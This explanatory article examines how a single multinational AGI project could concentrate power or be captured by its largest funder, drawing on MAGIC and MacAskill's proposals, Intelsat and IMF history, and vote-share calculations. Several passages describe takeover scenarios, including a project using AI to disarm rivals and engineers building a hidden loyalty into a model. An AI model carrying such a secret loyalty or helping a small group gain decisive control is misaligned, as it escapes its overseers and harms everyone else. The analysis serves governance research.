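# Power concentration and capture risks of a single joint AGI project

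## What a single joint AGI project would be

A joint AGI project would be a single organization that several governments set up and oversee to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people can. Most proposals also forbid everyone else to build such systems. Supporters hope that one closely watched developer could replace the race between companies and countries, and take more time over safety. But an organization with no lawful rivals would hold a great deal of power, and its largest funder, its own staff or its suppliers might end up in control of it.

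A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set the weights in a training run, in which computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the model's output. A large run keeps many thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months. The chips and the data centres around them are called compute. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, have generally needed the most compute. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who gets a copy and has enough chips can run the model.

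Much of the urgency behind these proposals comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and so greatly speeds up progress. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody else could catch up, and the leading developer would have little time to correct its mistakes.

States create an international organization through a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it and sets the organization's purpose and powers. Member states send delegates to a governing board or council, which approves the budget and makes the main decisions. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, does the daily work. For example, the member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sit on a Council, which appoints a Director-General to run the laboratory. In practice, the member states, the council or the secretariat can end up in control,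 even if the treaty gives control to another of them.

### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the stricter of the two most specific designs. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to train AI models above a set amount of compute, and its signatory states would outlaw larger training runs elsewhere. They suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they judged appropriate for the frontier models of 2023. Narrow systems, such as those for reading medical images or detecting fraud, would be unaffected.

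The 2023 threshold of 10²⁴ operations is now low. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the period, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a thousand of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Plenty of companies own that many, so applying the threshold today would put a good deal of ordinary commercial AI inside the monopoly. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. In response, Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC lower the threshold over time, which would widen the monopoly.

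Enforcement would begin with cloud-computing companies, which rent out data centres and already track their customers' usage. Each signatory would require providers on its territory to block runs above the limit, and the signatories would check on one another. Later they would track advanced chips and refuse to export them, or the equipment that makes them, to states that did not join or broke the rules. Member states would do most of this work. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a monitoring agency but do not say whether it would be part of MAGIC.

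The research would happen in one facility, cut off from the internet, in a geopolitically neutral country such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and sign agreements not to do similar work after leaving. They would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and move to stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. If they could not prove this, work would stop until somebody made a breakthrough.

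The proposal describes the project's powers in some detail but includes very little about who would exercise them. It has no voting rule, no governing board, and no procedure for appointing a director. It also doesn't specify who would decide that a system counted as proven safe and that work on a more powerful one could begin, which may be the most important decision MAGIC ever took. Membership would be open to all states, but Hausenloy and colleagues suggest broad participation only in the ban, with narrow participation in the most advanced work. They would also have findings vetted before researchers from signatory countries could see them. A member could therefore give up its own frontier AI without being able to see what the project was doing with the monopoly.

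They deliberately set aside political feasibility and the law of enforcement, and they present MAGIC as one possible scenario. They imagine the United States and a few other countries adopting national bans first, then building the treaty on those bans.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill started from the more political question of what the United States might agree to. He gave his answer in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He modeled his proposal on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. The core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the United States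 in charge of the rest.

Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join as an ordinary member.

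The project would hire one or more existing companies (MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) rather than gather the world's scientists in one place, as MAGIC would. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it would own the resulting models. Governments would vote in proportion to their investment, with an American majority and a higher voting threshold for major decisions. The founders would divide the weights and data centres among themselves to guard against an American takeover.

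MacAskill's summary and his draft treaty would give the project different degrees of monopoly. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. The treaty allows a member to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model is not gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's, and 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach it. Under the treaty, the project would have a monopoly only on large models that can speed up AI development, though it would also have the power to license all others above the threshold. A companion note in Forethought's series defends this narrower scope on the grounds that some capabilities, such as forecasting, help people manage the risks. Its author is unsure whether developers can separate helpful capabilities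 from dangerous ones in practice.

The power to license is still considerable. The project would rule on applications from its potential competitors, and the draft treaty lets it move the compute threshold as algorithms improve. In both designs, the monopoly holder helps decide how far its monopoly extends.

MacAskill is far more definite than the MAGIC proposal about who decides, but he leaves some large matters open. His outline requires any major decision to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty keeps only the first requirement, dropping the one that would count a small investor equally with a large one. The draft also contains no secretariat, although the board of government delegates would need someone to supervise the contracted companies' engineers, who would understand the models much better than the delegates could.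 An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived, but the draft has no rule for choosing its members.

The whole arrangement is also temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the project might be much stronger than the states renegotiating it. Forethought published the plan as work in progress, and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He lists concentration of power among his main hesitations about it.

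### Exclusive project or shared research centre

Both designs depend on an exclusive mandate, a rule that only the joint project may train AI above a set level, though MacAskill's treaty allows exceptions by permission. International science projects have mostly worked without such a rule. CERN has the Large Hadron Collider, and thirty-five nations are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, in France. Hausenloy and colleagues cite both as cases in which states keep control of a technology by concentrating it physically. But cost and complexity, rather than any treaty, stop a single country from building its own. A shared AI centre modelled on these projects would pool money, chips and researchers but leave companies and governments free to train whatever they liked.

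Most concerns about capture are much less serious if outsiders may compete. A member that believes the largest funder has taken over can withdraw and spend its money elsewhere, and scientists who object to the management can do the same work at another laboratory. An exclusive mandate would remove both options. A state that withdrew would face the export controls and trade restrictions that keep other outsiders from building their own AGI, and a scientist who resigned would be out of the field under MAGIC's employment terms. Control of the organization would also be worth far more, because nobody else could lawfully offer an alternative.

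The distinction is not always sharp. A centre with no legal monopoly might acquire one in practice if its budget were large enough and an intelligence explosion left others too far behind to catch up. MacAskill would accept that, since he wants the project to have a monopoly in law or in fact, and he proposes the very large training runs partly to put it decisively ahead. A shared centre can also have a domineering funder or a slow bureaucracy, as any international body can.

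The popular label "CERN for AI" is not very informative unless the reader also knows whether the proposal includes a ban. Koukoulopoulos (2026) uses the name in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, where he urges scientists to organize a response to AI's arrival in mathematics after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. That aim does not require limiting anyone's training runs.

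### The situation in December 2026

No joint AGI project exists. Private companies train the frontier models, in competition with one another, and American companies are ahead.

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, wrote in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Their alternative was an agreed cap on how much frontier AI may improve each year. In 2026, laboratory heads called for something much closer to the cap than to a joint project.

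In September, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but objected to letting the industry police itself. In November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for American legislation, including testing, outside evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which would fit poorly with building AGI together.

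Altman and Brockman now propose, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that each step past a limit require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they have not said where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They also credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, which is close to an argument against a single project. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pressed for independent oversight of the most powerful models, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). Such an overseer would examine what the companies build but build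 nothing itself. None of these plans, as their proponents have described them, involves joint development.

No government appears to have proposed it either, although an obscure or private initiative could have escaped notice. The closest recent diplomatic agreement is the Kyoto Vision, which the United States and 16 other countries endorsed in October. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes an agreement about using AI in science: wider access for researchers to AI tools, data and computing; new ways of funding research; and support for young scientists. Six of MacAskill's nine founding states are among the signatories, so they are used to cooperating, but the declaration's three areas of work do not include building frontier models together. Discussion of cooperation between the United States and China focuses on safety. Amodei welcomed White House steps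 towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, went a little further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), suggesting that the two countries share AI research.

MacAskill does not expect a joint project under present conditions. He wrote his treaty in case some event suddenly changes political opinion and leaders move fast to create one. Those leaders would probably start from whatever drafts they could find.

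## What concentration of power means here

People who worry that a joint AGI project would concentrate power may mean any of four things. The project's AI might be far more capable than anyone else's. Very few people might direct it. Courts, legislatures, journalists and other states might be too weak or too ill-informed to restrain those people. The arrangement might be hard to undo. An organization can have one of these features without the others, and each feature needs a different remedy. For instance, adding seats to the board would not shrink the project's lead, and setting an expiry date would not help outsiders learn what was happening inside.

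"Power" here means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, which is how Bales uses the word in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Money is one example. Very capable AI would be another, since its owner could use it for almost anything, including making money.

A project can gain a lead by improving its own AI or by holding everyone else back. MAGIC would rely mostly on holding others back, while MacAskill's design would do both.

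Fewer people could be in charge of the project than it appears. Nine governments might send delegates to the board, but delegates take instructions, so control might rest with nine heads of government, or with one if a single country had most of the votes. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse an order. If obedient AI systems did those jobs, a small group could hold power without their cooperation.

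An outside check works only if someone can find out what the project is doing and someone can stop it. An inspector with full access but no authority is not much use, and neither is a court that never hears about the problem.

The treaty's terms for ending the arrangement may matter less than whether others could end it against the wishes of those in control. An expiry date like the one in MacAskill's draft is little use if the project has become more powerful than its members by then. Safeguards, by contrast, may be too easy to undo. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, power-seeking people in authority might remove any that became inconvenient.

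### A monopoly, a nuclear power and a central bank

For much of the twentieth century AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. But the US government was far stronger than AT&T and could take it to court. In 1984 the company gave up its local telephone networks to settle an antitrust case. Outside checks worked despite AT&T's enormous lead in its market, and the monopoly was reversible.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. An American president can order their use without anyone else's consent, so control over them can hardly be narrower. Yet the monopoly did not let the United States govern the Soviet Union, or even stop it from building a bomb. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating others may require much more than the ability to threaten them with destruction. Advanced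 AI might be able to run a country's ministries and watch its citizens, which a bomb cannot do. Nuclear arsenals have also proved hard to reverse, and South Africa is the only state that built its own and then dismantled it.

On paper, a central bank looks most like a joint AGI project. The Federal Reserve has a legal monopoly on issuing dollar banknotes, and a committee with twelve votes sets interest rates that affect much of the world. Most people tolerate this power because Congress chose the bank's goals, regularly questions its chair and could rewrite its governing law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses the Federal Reserve as an example of discretion that need not make anyone less free, as long as the bank is held to publicly known goals and permitted means.

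The European Central Bank is harder to rein in, because changing its mandate requires a treaty amendment that every EU member state must ratify. A joint AGI project would also rest on a treaty, and it might have the means to resist the states that created it, which control over interest rates does not give a central bank. An exclusive mandate and a small committee are tolerable when a stronger body can take the mandate away, but if the project's lead in AI were large enough, no body would be stronger than the project.

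### How the first AGI project could become a world government

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe the extreme case in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that they published as work in progress. They think that whoever builds AGI first could become a world government in practice, without anybody having planned one. Their argument has three premises:

1. The project's governing board decides what its AI is aligned to, meaning whose instructions and which principles the AI follows.
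2. An intelligence explosion gives the project a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Nobody checks the project in time.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other things, big enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). In a scenario they call speculative, MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a project that automates over 99% of the economy, rapidly builds an army, disarms other powers without bloodshed and prevents anyone else from developing superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly everything. The project might then give power back, perhaps by publishing its model weights, but only if it chose to.

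They assume that alignment is achievable and that the board would have final say over the document that describes how the AI should behave. A reader who commented on the version posted as *Thoughts on AGI and world government* doubted that people would stay in charge at all. If the AI obeyed its masters, they could soon make themselves as intelligent as it was and stop being human in any ordinary sense. If its values included preserving human rule against any challenger, the AI would be the actual ruler. A more mundane problem is that the engineers who turn the board's approved document into training might build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Both objections cast doubt on the board's control, but in either case somebody or something else would have the advantage over the rest of the world.

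Bottlenecks are a better reason to doubt that the advantage would arise. MacAskill and Hadshar say that the size of the advantage depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it stays fast and how much the project depends on outsiders. Chip factories take years to build, and AI researchers, however clever they are, may have to wait for experiments to finish. Competitors could catch up during these delays.

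In his 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson examines whether an economic lead would grow or shrink. If two economies grow by the same percentage every year, one that starts out twice as large stays twice as large. AGI could change that, because countries could spend their output on more AI labour, which would produce more output to reinvest. Larger economies would then grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output. Suppose one country starts at 10% growth a year and another, half its size, at 5%. The first economy is three times as large as the second after five years and eleven times as large after nine. At ten years the formula gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real economy's growth.

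Trade complicates this because the United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of the world economy on its side, which the United States and its allies together already have. Technology also spreads, since followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and competing American companies would want to sell AI services to factories abroad. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

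That may be too much to expect of one country with many competing companies, but a joint project with an exclusive mandate, export controls and secret research would be such an effort. So the argument from copying is strong against a company that happens to be ahead, but a good deal weaker against a coalition of rich countries organized to prevent it. The argument would still have force if China stayed outside the project and close behind it.

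In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated 4,000 contests between two economies, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth, the lead faded. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of these cases involved self-reinforcing AI progress. In the rest, the gap kept widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader was about 30% richer on average.

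These shares of simulations should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew the unknown quantities from deliberately wide ranges, so the results partly reflect those ranges. The simulations also leave out alliances and political responses. A richer country cannot necessarily coerce a poorer one. Even where progress fed on itself, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, much slower than the sudden takeover MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind.

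Sytsma found that other states would need to start reacting early, even with ten years to do so. In some simulations the follower waited until the leader was five times richer and then did everything it could to restrict the leader's chips and slow its research. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of the cases with it.

Governments also have cruder methods than trade policy, including sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical. Much depends on whether a government could recognize the dangerous moment before it passed, and whether it would really attack another nuclear power's data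 centres based on that judgment.

MacAskill and Hadshar accept that other countries might threaten war, or withhold equipment needed to make chips, until the leader shared its weights. They think a multinational project is less likely to face such pressure, because it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the entire chip supply chain. A joint project would thus weaken outside checks, but its member governments could check each other.

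A footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government* roughly estimates how much the inside checks reduce the risk. If any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of harbouring authoritarian ambitions, and n leaders would have to act together to make the project autocratic, the chance that all of them are willing is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders. This assumes the leaders are independent, but a political movement or a crisis can affect several allied countries at once. And n depends on the voting rules, so adding members does not necessarily raise it. MacAskill's own plan gives the United States a majority, so n is one for ordinary decisions and the risk is again 20%.

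The world-government scenario requires a lot to go right for the project, or wrong for everyone else. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that nobody can currently rule out an intelligence explosion fast and concentrated enough to produce it, which seems reasonable. They treat this possibility as a reason to prefer a temporary arrangement under several democracies.

### What changes when rivals disappear

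A project could have too much power without coming close to ruling the world. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024; updated 2025) examines the more ordinary ways this could happen. It compares a single Western project, closely tied to the US government, with several competing Western ones. It does not discuss an international project, to which some of its arguments apply better than others.

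If all the projects merge into one, the remaining project has everyone's resources but no rival engineers, who are the people best placed to catch it misbehaving. They know what malpractice looks like and have a strong incentive to expose it. Without them, it would probably be easier to install a secret loyalty in the AI unnoticed. The project would also have less reason to prove that its AI serves the public rather than its developer. These problems apply to a joint project too, and an exclusive mandate would make them worse, because no outsider could lawfully gain experience with comparable models. Member governments could partly replace the missing rivals if they employed enough experts of their own and those experts could examine the weights.

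Hadshar and Davidson also expect everyone else to have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies lose customers if they don't offer good models soon and at a reasonable price. A sole developer can keep its best systems to itself, which leaves the rest of the world poorer and less able to resist it. The founders of a joint project could use its charter to require it to sell access to its models, but they might prefer to reserve the strongest systems for their own governments.

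Finally, a single project would be closer to the government. Officials have limited time and, as Hadshar and Davidson note, there is only one President. A single project would get all the White House attention that five projects would have to share, along with more of the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. A joint project should be more independent, since its members have different leaders, although an American majority and American contractors would reduce this advantage.

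Rules could replace some of what competition does. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, making its risk analyses widely available, and restricting its right to lobby or invest in the media. To limit a leading developer's advantage, they would also consider requiring it to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model. But a project can drop a rule more easily than it can ignore a competitor, which is one reason Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a single Western project. Requiring the sale of weights would also make little sense under an exclusive mandate, because there would be no rival developers to buy them.

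### Power in good hands

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *AI centralization and the One Ring*, objects to such power even if its holder never abuses it, because a project that gathers enough power to take over the world abruptly disempowers every other country, organization and person. A large international coalition would be better than a company or a single country, but still somewhat illegitimate unless citizens had agreed to it and, ideally, oversaw it. In a fast intelligence explosion, there might be no time to ask them.

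Cotton-Barratt compares the rest of the world to a slave with a benevolent master, an analogy that comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit thinks freedom requires not being dominated, that is, not being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit recalls the American colonists' complaint that a British parliament able to take one penny from them could also take their last, which left them at its mercy however kind it was.

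People can lack freedom even when nobody interferes with them, though a common alternative view denies this. Against that view, the encyclopedia's later entry uses the example of a colony whose imperial rulers mostly leave it alone. The colony wins its independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. Interference has increased, but it would be strange to say that the people have become less free. By the same reasoning, a joint project that cured diseases and sent everyone a generous income would still dominate them if it could stop whenever it liked. Ending that domination would require giving the project's directors less power or making them answer to somebody, not appointing kinder ones.

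Philosophers disagree about what makes power answerable. Some think it is enough for effective, publicly known rules to control it. Others think the people subject to it must control it, directly or indirectly. A project that obeyed a well-enforced charter might meet the first standard but not the second, most obviously if it had power over people in countries that had not joined.

Cotton-Barratt also has a more practical worry. Most people behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them if they don't. Very powerful people escape those pressures, hear less criticism and may have got where they are by being less scrupulous than their competitors. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues instead that it is the struggle for power that corrupts people, and that a moderately well-meaning person whose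 power was truly secure would tend to improve. This is hard to test, since hardly any ruler in history has been truly secure. Somebody would also first have to win control of the project, which is the kind of struggle the paper describes as corrupting. Even if the theory were right, it would not answer Pettit, because people would still have a master, even if that master was improving.

### The price of safety

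Some concentration may still be worth accepting. Cotton-Barratt, whose essay is deliberately one-sided, grants that many separate developers might find it harder to maintain high safety standards. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends spreading AI capabilities among many parties so that no small group can seize power, but adds that wide distribution has its own dangers. With more developers, it is more likely that at least one will lose control of an AI system or have its weights stolen.

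Pettit's account leaves room for this reply, because freedom from domination is one good among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents, who have a good deal of unchecked power over their children. Hardly anyone wants to abolish that power, but laws that protect children have rightly limited it.

How much concentration to accept depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Suppose, for illustration, that a single project would raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 10% and cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a third. If the catastrophe risk started at 30%, it would fall by ten percentage points, and the trade would be worthwhile unless dictatorship was more than twice as bad as catastrophe. If it started at 6%, it would fall by only two points, and the trade would be worthwhile only if dictatorship was less than 40% as bad as catastrophe. Hadshar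 and Davidson put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, but acknowledge that many people's estimates are higher and that a higher estimate could change their minds.

Safety is also a much better argument for some kinds of concentration than for others. It may justify banning rival projects, which would give the joint project a large lead. It does not obviously justify letting a handful of people direct the project, shielding it from the courts or making it permanent. The exception is security. The weights are harder to steal when fewer people can access them, but everyone else must then trust those few people.

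## Capture by the largest funder

Capture is control of an organization, in fact if not in law, by a party whose interests differ from the organization's stated purpose. The country that pays most of a joint project's bills is best placed to capture it. That country would probably be the United States, which has the leading AI companies and would be unlikely to join on terms that gave it a minor role. A funder has formal control through its votes, vetoes and other rights under the treaty. It can gain informal control by threatening to leave, hosting the headquarters, supplying the contractors or lending its own officials to the staff. The staff may also guess what the funder wants and do it without being asked.

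MacAskill would openly give the US a majority of votes. This is not capture in itself, since the other members would know what they were signing. Capture becomes a concern if the US uses its votes against the project's purpose, or turns out to have more votes than the other members realized.

### Counting the votes

In MacAskill's plan, published with Forethought, members vote in proportion to how much of the project they own. The US gets 52%, and the eight other founders get 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries that have kept to the limits on training and have not attacked any member. The last 23% is for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies get no votes.

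Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's outline, the agreement of six of the nine founders. The US could block any major decision, because everyone else combined has only 48%. To pass one, it would need another 14.7% of the votes and the agreement of five other founders.

This protects the other members only if the right decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list includes choosing the company that develops the AI, constraining the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. It does not include moving the compute threshold or approving a member's own large training run, so it seems the US alone could decide whether Japan may train a frontier model. The list does include enforcing the treaty, but that lets the US veto enforcement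 against itself.

Because the draft no longer requires the founders' agreement, the US could pass a major decision over the objections of all eight other founders if it won 14.7 of the 33 percentage points of the vote held by non-founders. Countries that wanted American favours might vote with it.

Company shares, which carry no votes, create a further problem. MacAskill does not specify whether they still count towards the total when vote shares are calculated. If they don't, and companies bought the whole 23%, the US's 52% of the equity would give it 67.5% of the votes (52/77). That is just over two-thirds, so the US could take every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty.

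The US might have this power on the first day. The project would sell the 23% in stages, and unsold shares would presumably carry no votes. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, since those countries need not be members. If it does not, the US would reach two-thirds as soon as companies held 12% of the equity. The draft allows companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, and most of these are American. American companies that invested would increase their government's power without getting any votes themselves.

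The table shows the results when the only requirement for a major decision is two-thirds of the votes that count. The last row adds a limit on the American share, like the one Intelsat adopted in 1973.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of votes | US passes ordinary decisions alone | US passes major decisions alone | US can block major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | Yes | No | Yes |
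| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | Yes | No | Yes |
| All except the 23% on sale | 67.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All shares, with the US capped at 40% | 40% | No | No | Yes |

The gap looks like an oversight in a rough draft. One sentence in the treaty requiring two-thirds of all equity, rather than two-thirds of voting equity, would close it. Restoring the founders' agreement would also close it.

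### How often a vote matters

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so the member with 2 votes is as powerful as the others.

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power. A member is decisive in a group if the group could pass a decision by voting yes, but the decision would fail if that member switched to no. A member's index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. In the example, each member's index is one-third.

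Under the simplifying assumptions that the eight smaller founders have equal shares and the other 33% always votes as one bloc, 94 groups can pass a major decision under MacAskill's outline. Of these, 93 contain the US, the bloc and at least five smaller founders. The other consists of all nine founders without the bloc, whose combined 67% of the votes just reaches two-thirds. The US is decisive in all 94 groups, the bloc in 92 and each smaller founder in 36. The US therefore has about 20% of the 474 decisive positions, the bloc 19% and each smaller founder 7.6%.

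The results are very different under the draft treaty's version, which omits the clause on the founders' agreement. 257 groups can then pass a decision, and in nearly all of them the US and the bloc have enough votes by themselves. The US and the bloc each have an index of about 49%, while each smaller founder's index falls to 0.2%. Omitting this one clause would therefore take away almost all of Canada's or the Netherlands' power over the most important decisions. On ordinary decisions, the US has an index of 100% under either version.

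These figures are better for comparing rules than for predicting votes. The calculation treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, but several founders depend on the US for their defence and might seldom oppose it. The many countries that share the 33% would not always agree with each other either. But US pressure would mostly make the smaller founders weaker than the index implies, so taking it into account does not make the draft more acceptable.

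### What happened at Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organization MacAskill uses as his model, began with an even larger American majority. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US had 60.1% of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including domestic calls helped the US because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. New members would dilute everyone's share, but a limit on their total votes kept the US from falling below 50.5%.

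Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the US had to win over at least one European member. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. MacAskill's two-thirds rule is about as demanding as the 12.5% rule was at first, because under both the US needs a little under a third of the other members' votes.

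The US had more influence than its votes alone gave it. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. The US also got its preferred technology, satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator, which suited its military and its plans to reach developing countries. Members made most decisions unanimously, but partners have fewer decisions to dispute when they join after the largest funder has chosen the manager and ordered the equipment.

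The US promised to renegotiate in exchange for this early control. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the US used the system, and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. The US had wanted to keep the ban on rival regional systems, but the members agreed on a procedure for allowing them.

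Intelsat is therefore a case of a dominant funder giving up its majority on schedule, but the US's reasons for doing so may not apply to AGI. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the US had already made the early choices, which it cared about most. Forethought acknowledges that the US may be less willing to make the same trade if it expects its dominance to grow. MacAskill also makes treaty amendments a major decision, so the US could refuse any new terms it disliked.

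### Influence with a sixth of the votes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, is a harder test of formal rules, because no member has close to a majority. The US has about 16% of the votes. Amending the IMF's founding treaty or changing members' shares takes 85% of the votes, so the US is the only country that can block these decisions alone. In March 2026, it had a similar share, 16.05%, at the World Bank, which lends for economic development (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026, *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*).

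Formal votes are rare at both institutions. The chair of the IMF's executive board normally judges the "sense of the meeting", meaning a position whose supporters would have enough votes to win, so voting shares affect the outcome even when nobody votes. The US share of 16% is not enough by itself to get a loan approved, but political scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence that the US can also get loans approved.

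Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, examined the conditions, such as cutting a deficit or privatizing an industry, that the IMF attached to loans in 96 countries from 1992 to 2002. Stone sorted them into 19 categories and counted how many applied to each borrower at each review. Countries that received American aid were 39% more likely to have a loan programme approved. Aid from other rich countries made no detectable difference.

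Borrowers that received more American aid also faced lighter conditions, but only when they badly needed the loan. For a vulnerable country with a capable government, a one-standard-deviation increase in aid was associated with one-third fewer categories of conditions. Countries in less trouble saw no such reduction, and some faced more conditions than usual. Stone's explanation is that borrowers save their influence with Washington for emergencies. The pattern is fairly persuasive evidence of influence, since it would be odd for some unrelated advantage of aid recipients to appear only in a crisis.

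The US manages this with a sixth of the votes partly because the IMF is in Washington and partly because other members don't try very hard. IMF rules keep most of the board out of loan negotiations, and directors do not see the confidential briefs that set the negotiators' limits. Yet the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travelled, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The secrecy was supposed to protect the staff from politics, but it gave an advantage to the one government that had other ways of getting the information. A joint AGI project would have much stronger reasons for secrecy and might have the same problem.

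Stone calls the arrangement informal governance. Normally, the staff follow policies that all the main members broadly support. When something urgent comes up, the US takes temporary control, and the others accept this because they would rather have the US inside the organization than acting alone. In the later book *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone tested the idea with IMF archives, interviews, loan records and five financial crises between 1994 and 2001, and extended it to the World Trade Organization and the European Union. Stone argues that if powerful states take control too often, the organization loses the legitimacy that makes it useful to them.

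That limit is less reassuring for an AGI project. The IMF still does most of its job properly if its largest funder sways one decision in twenty, but in an AGI project that one decision might be whether to deploy a system that gives its controllers a decisive lead.

### Favours and guesswork

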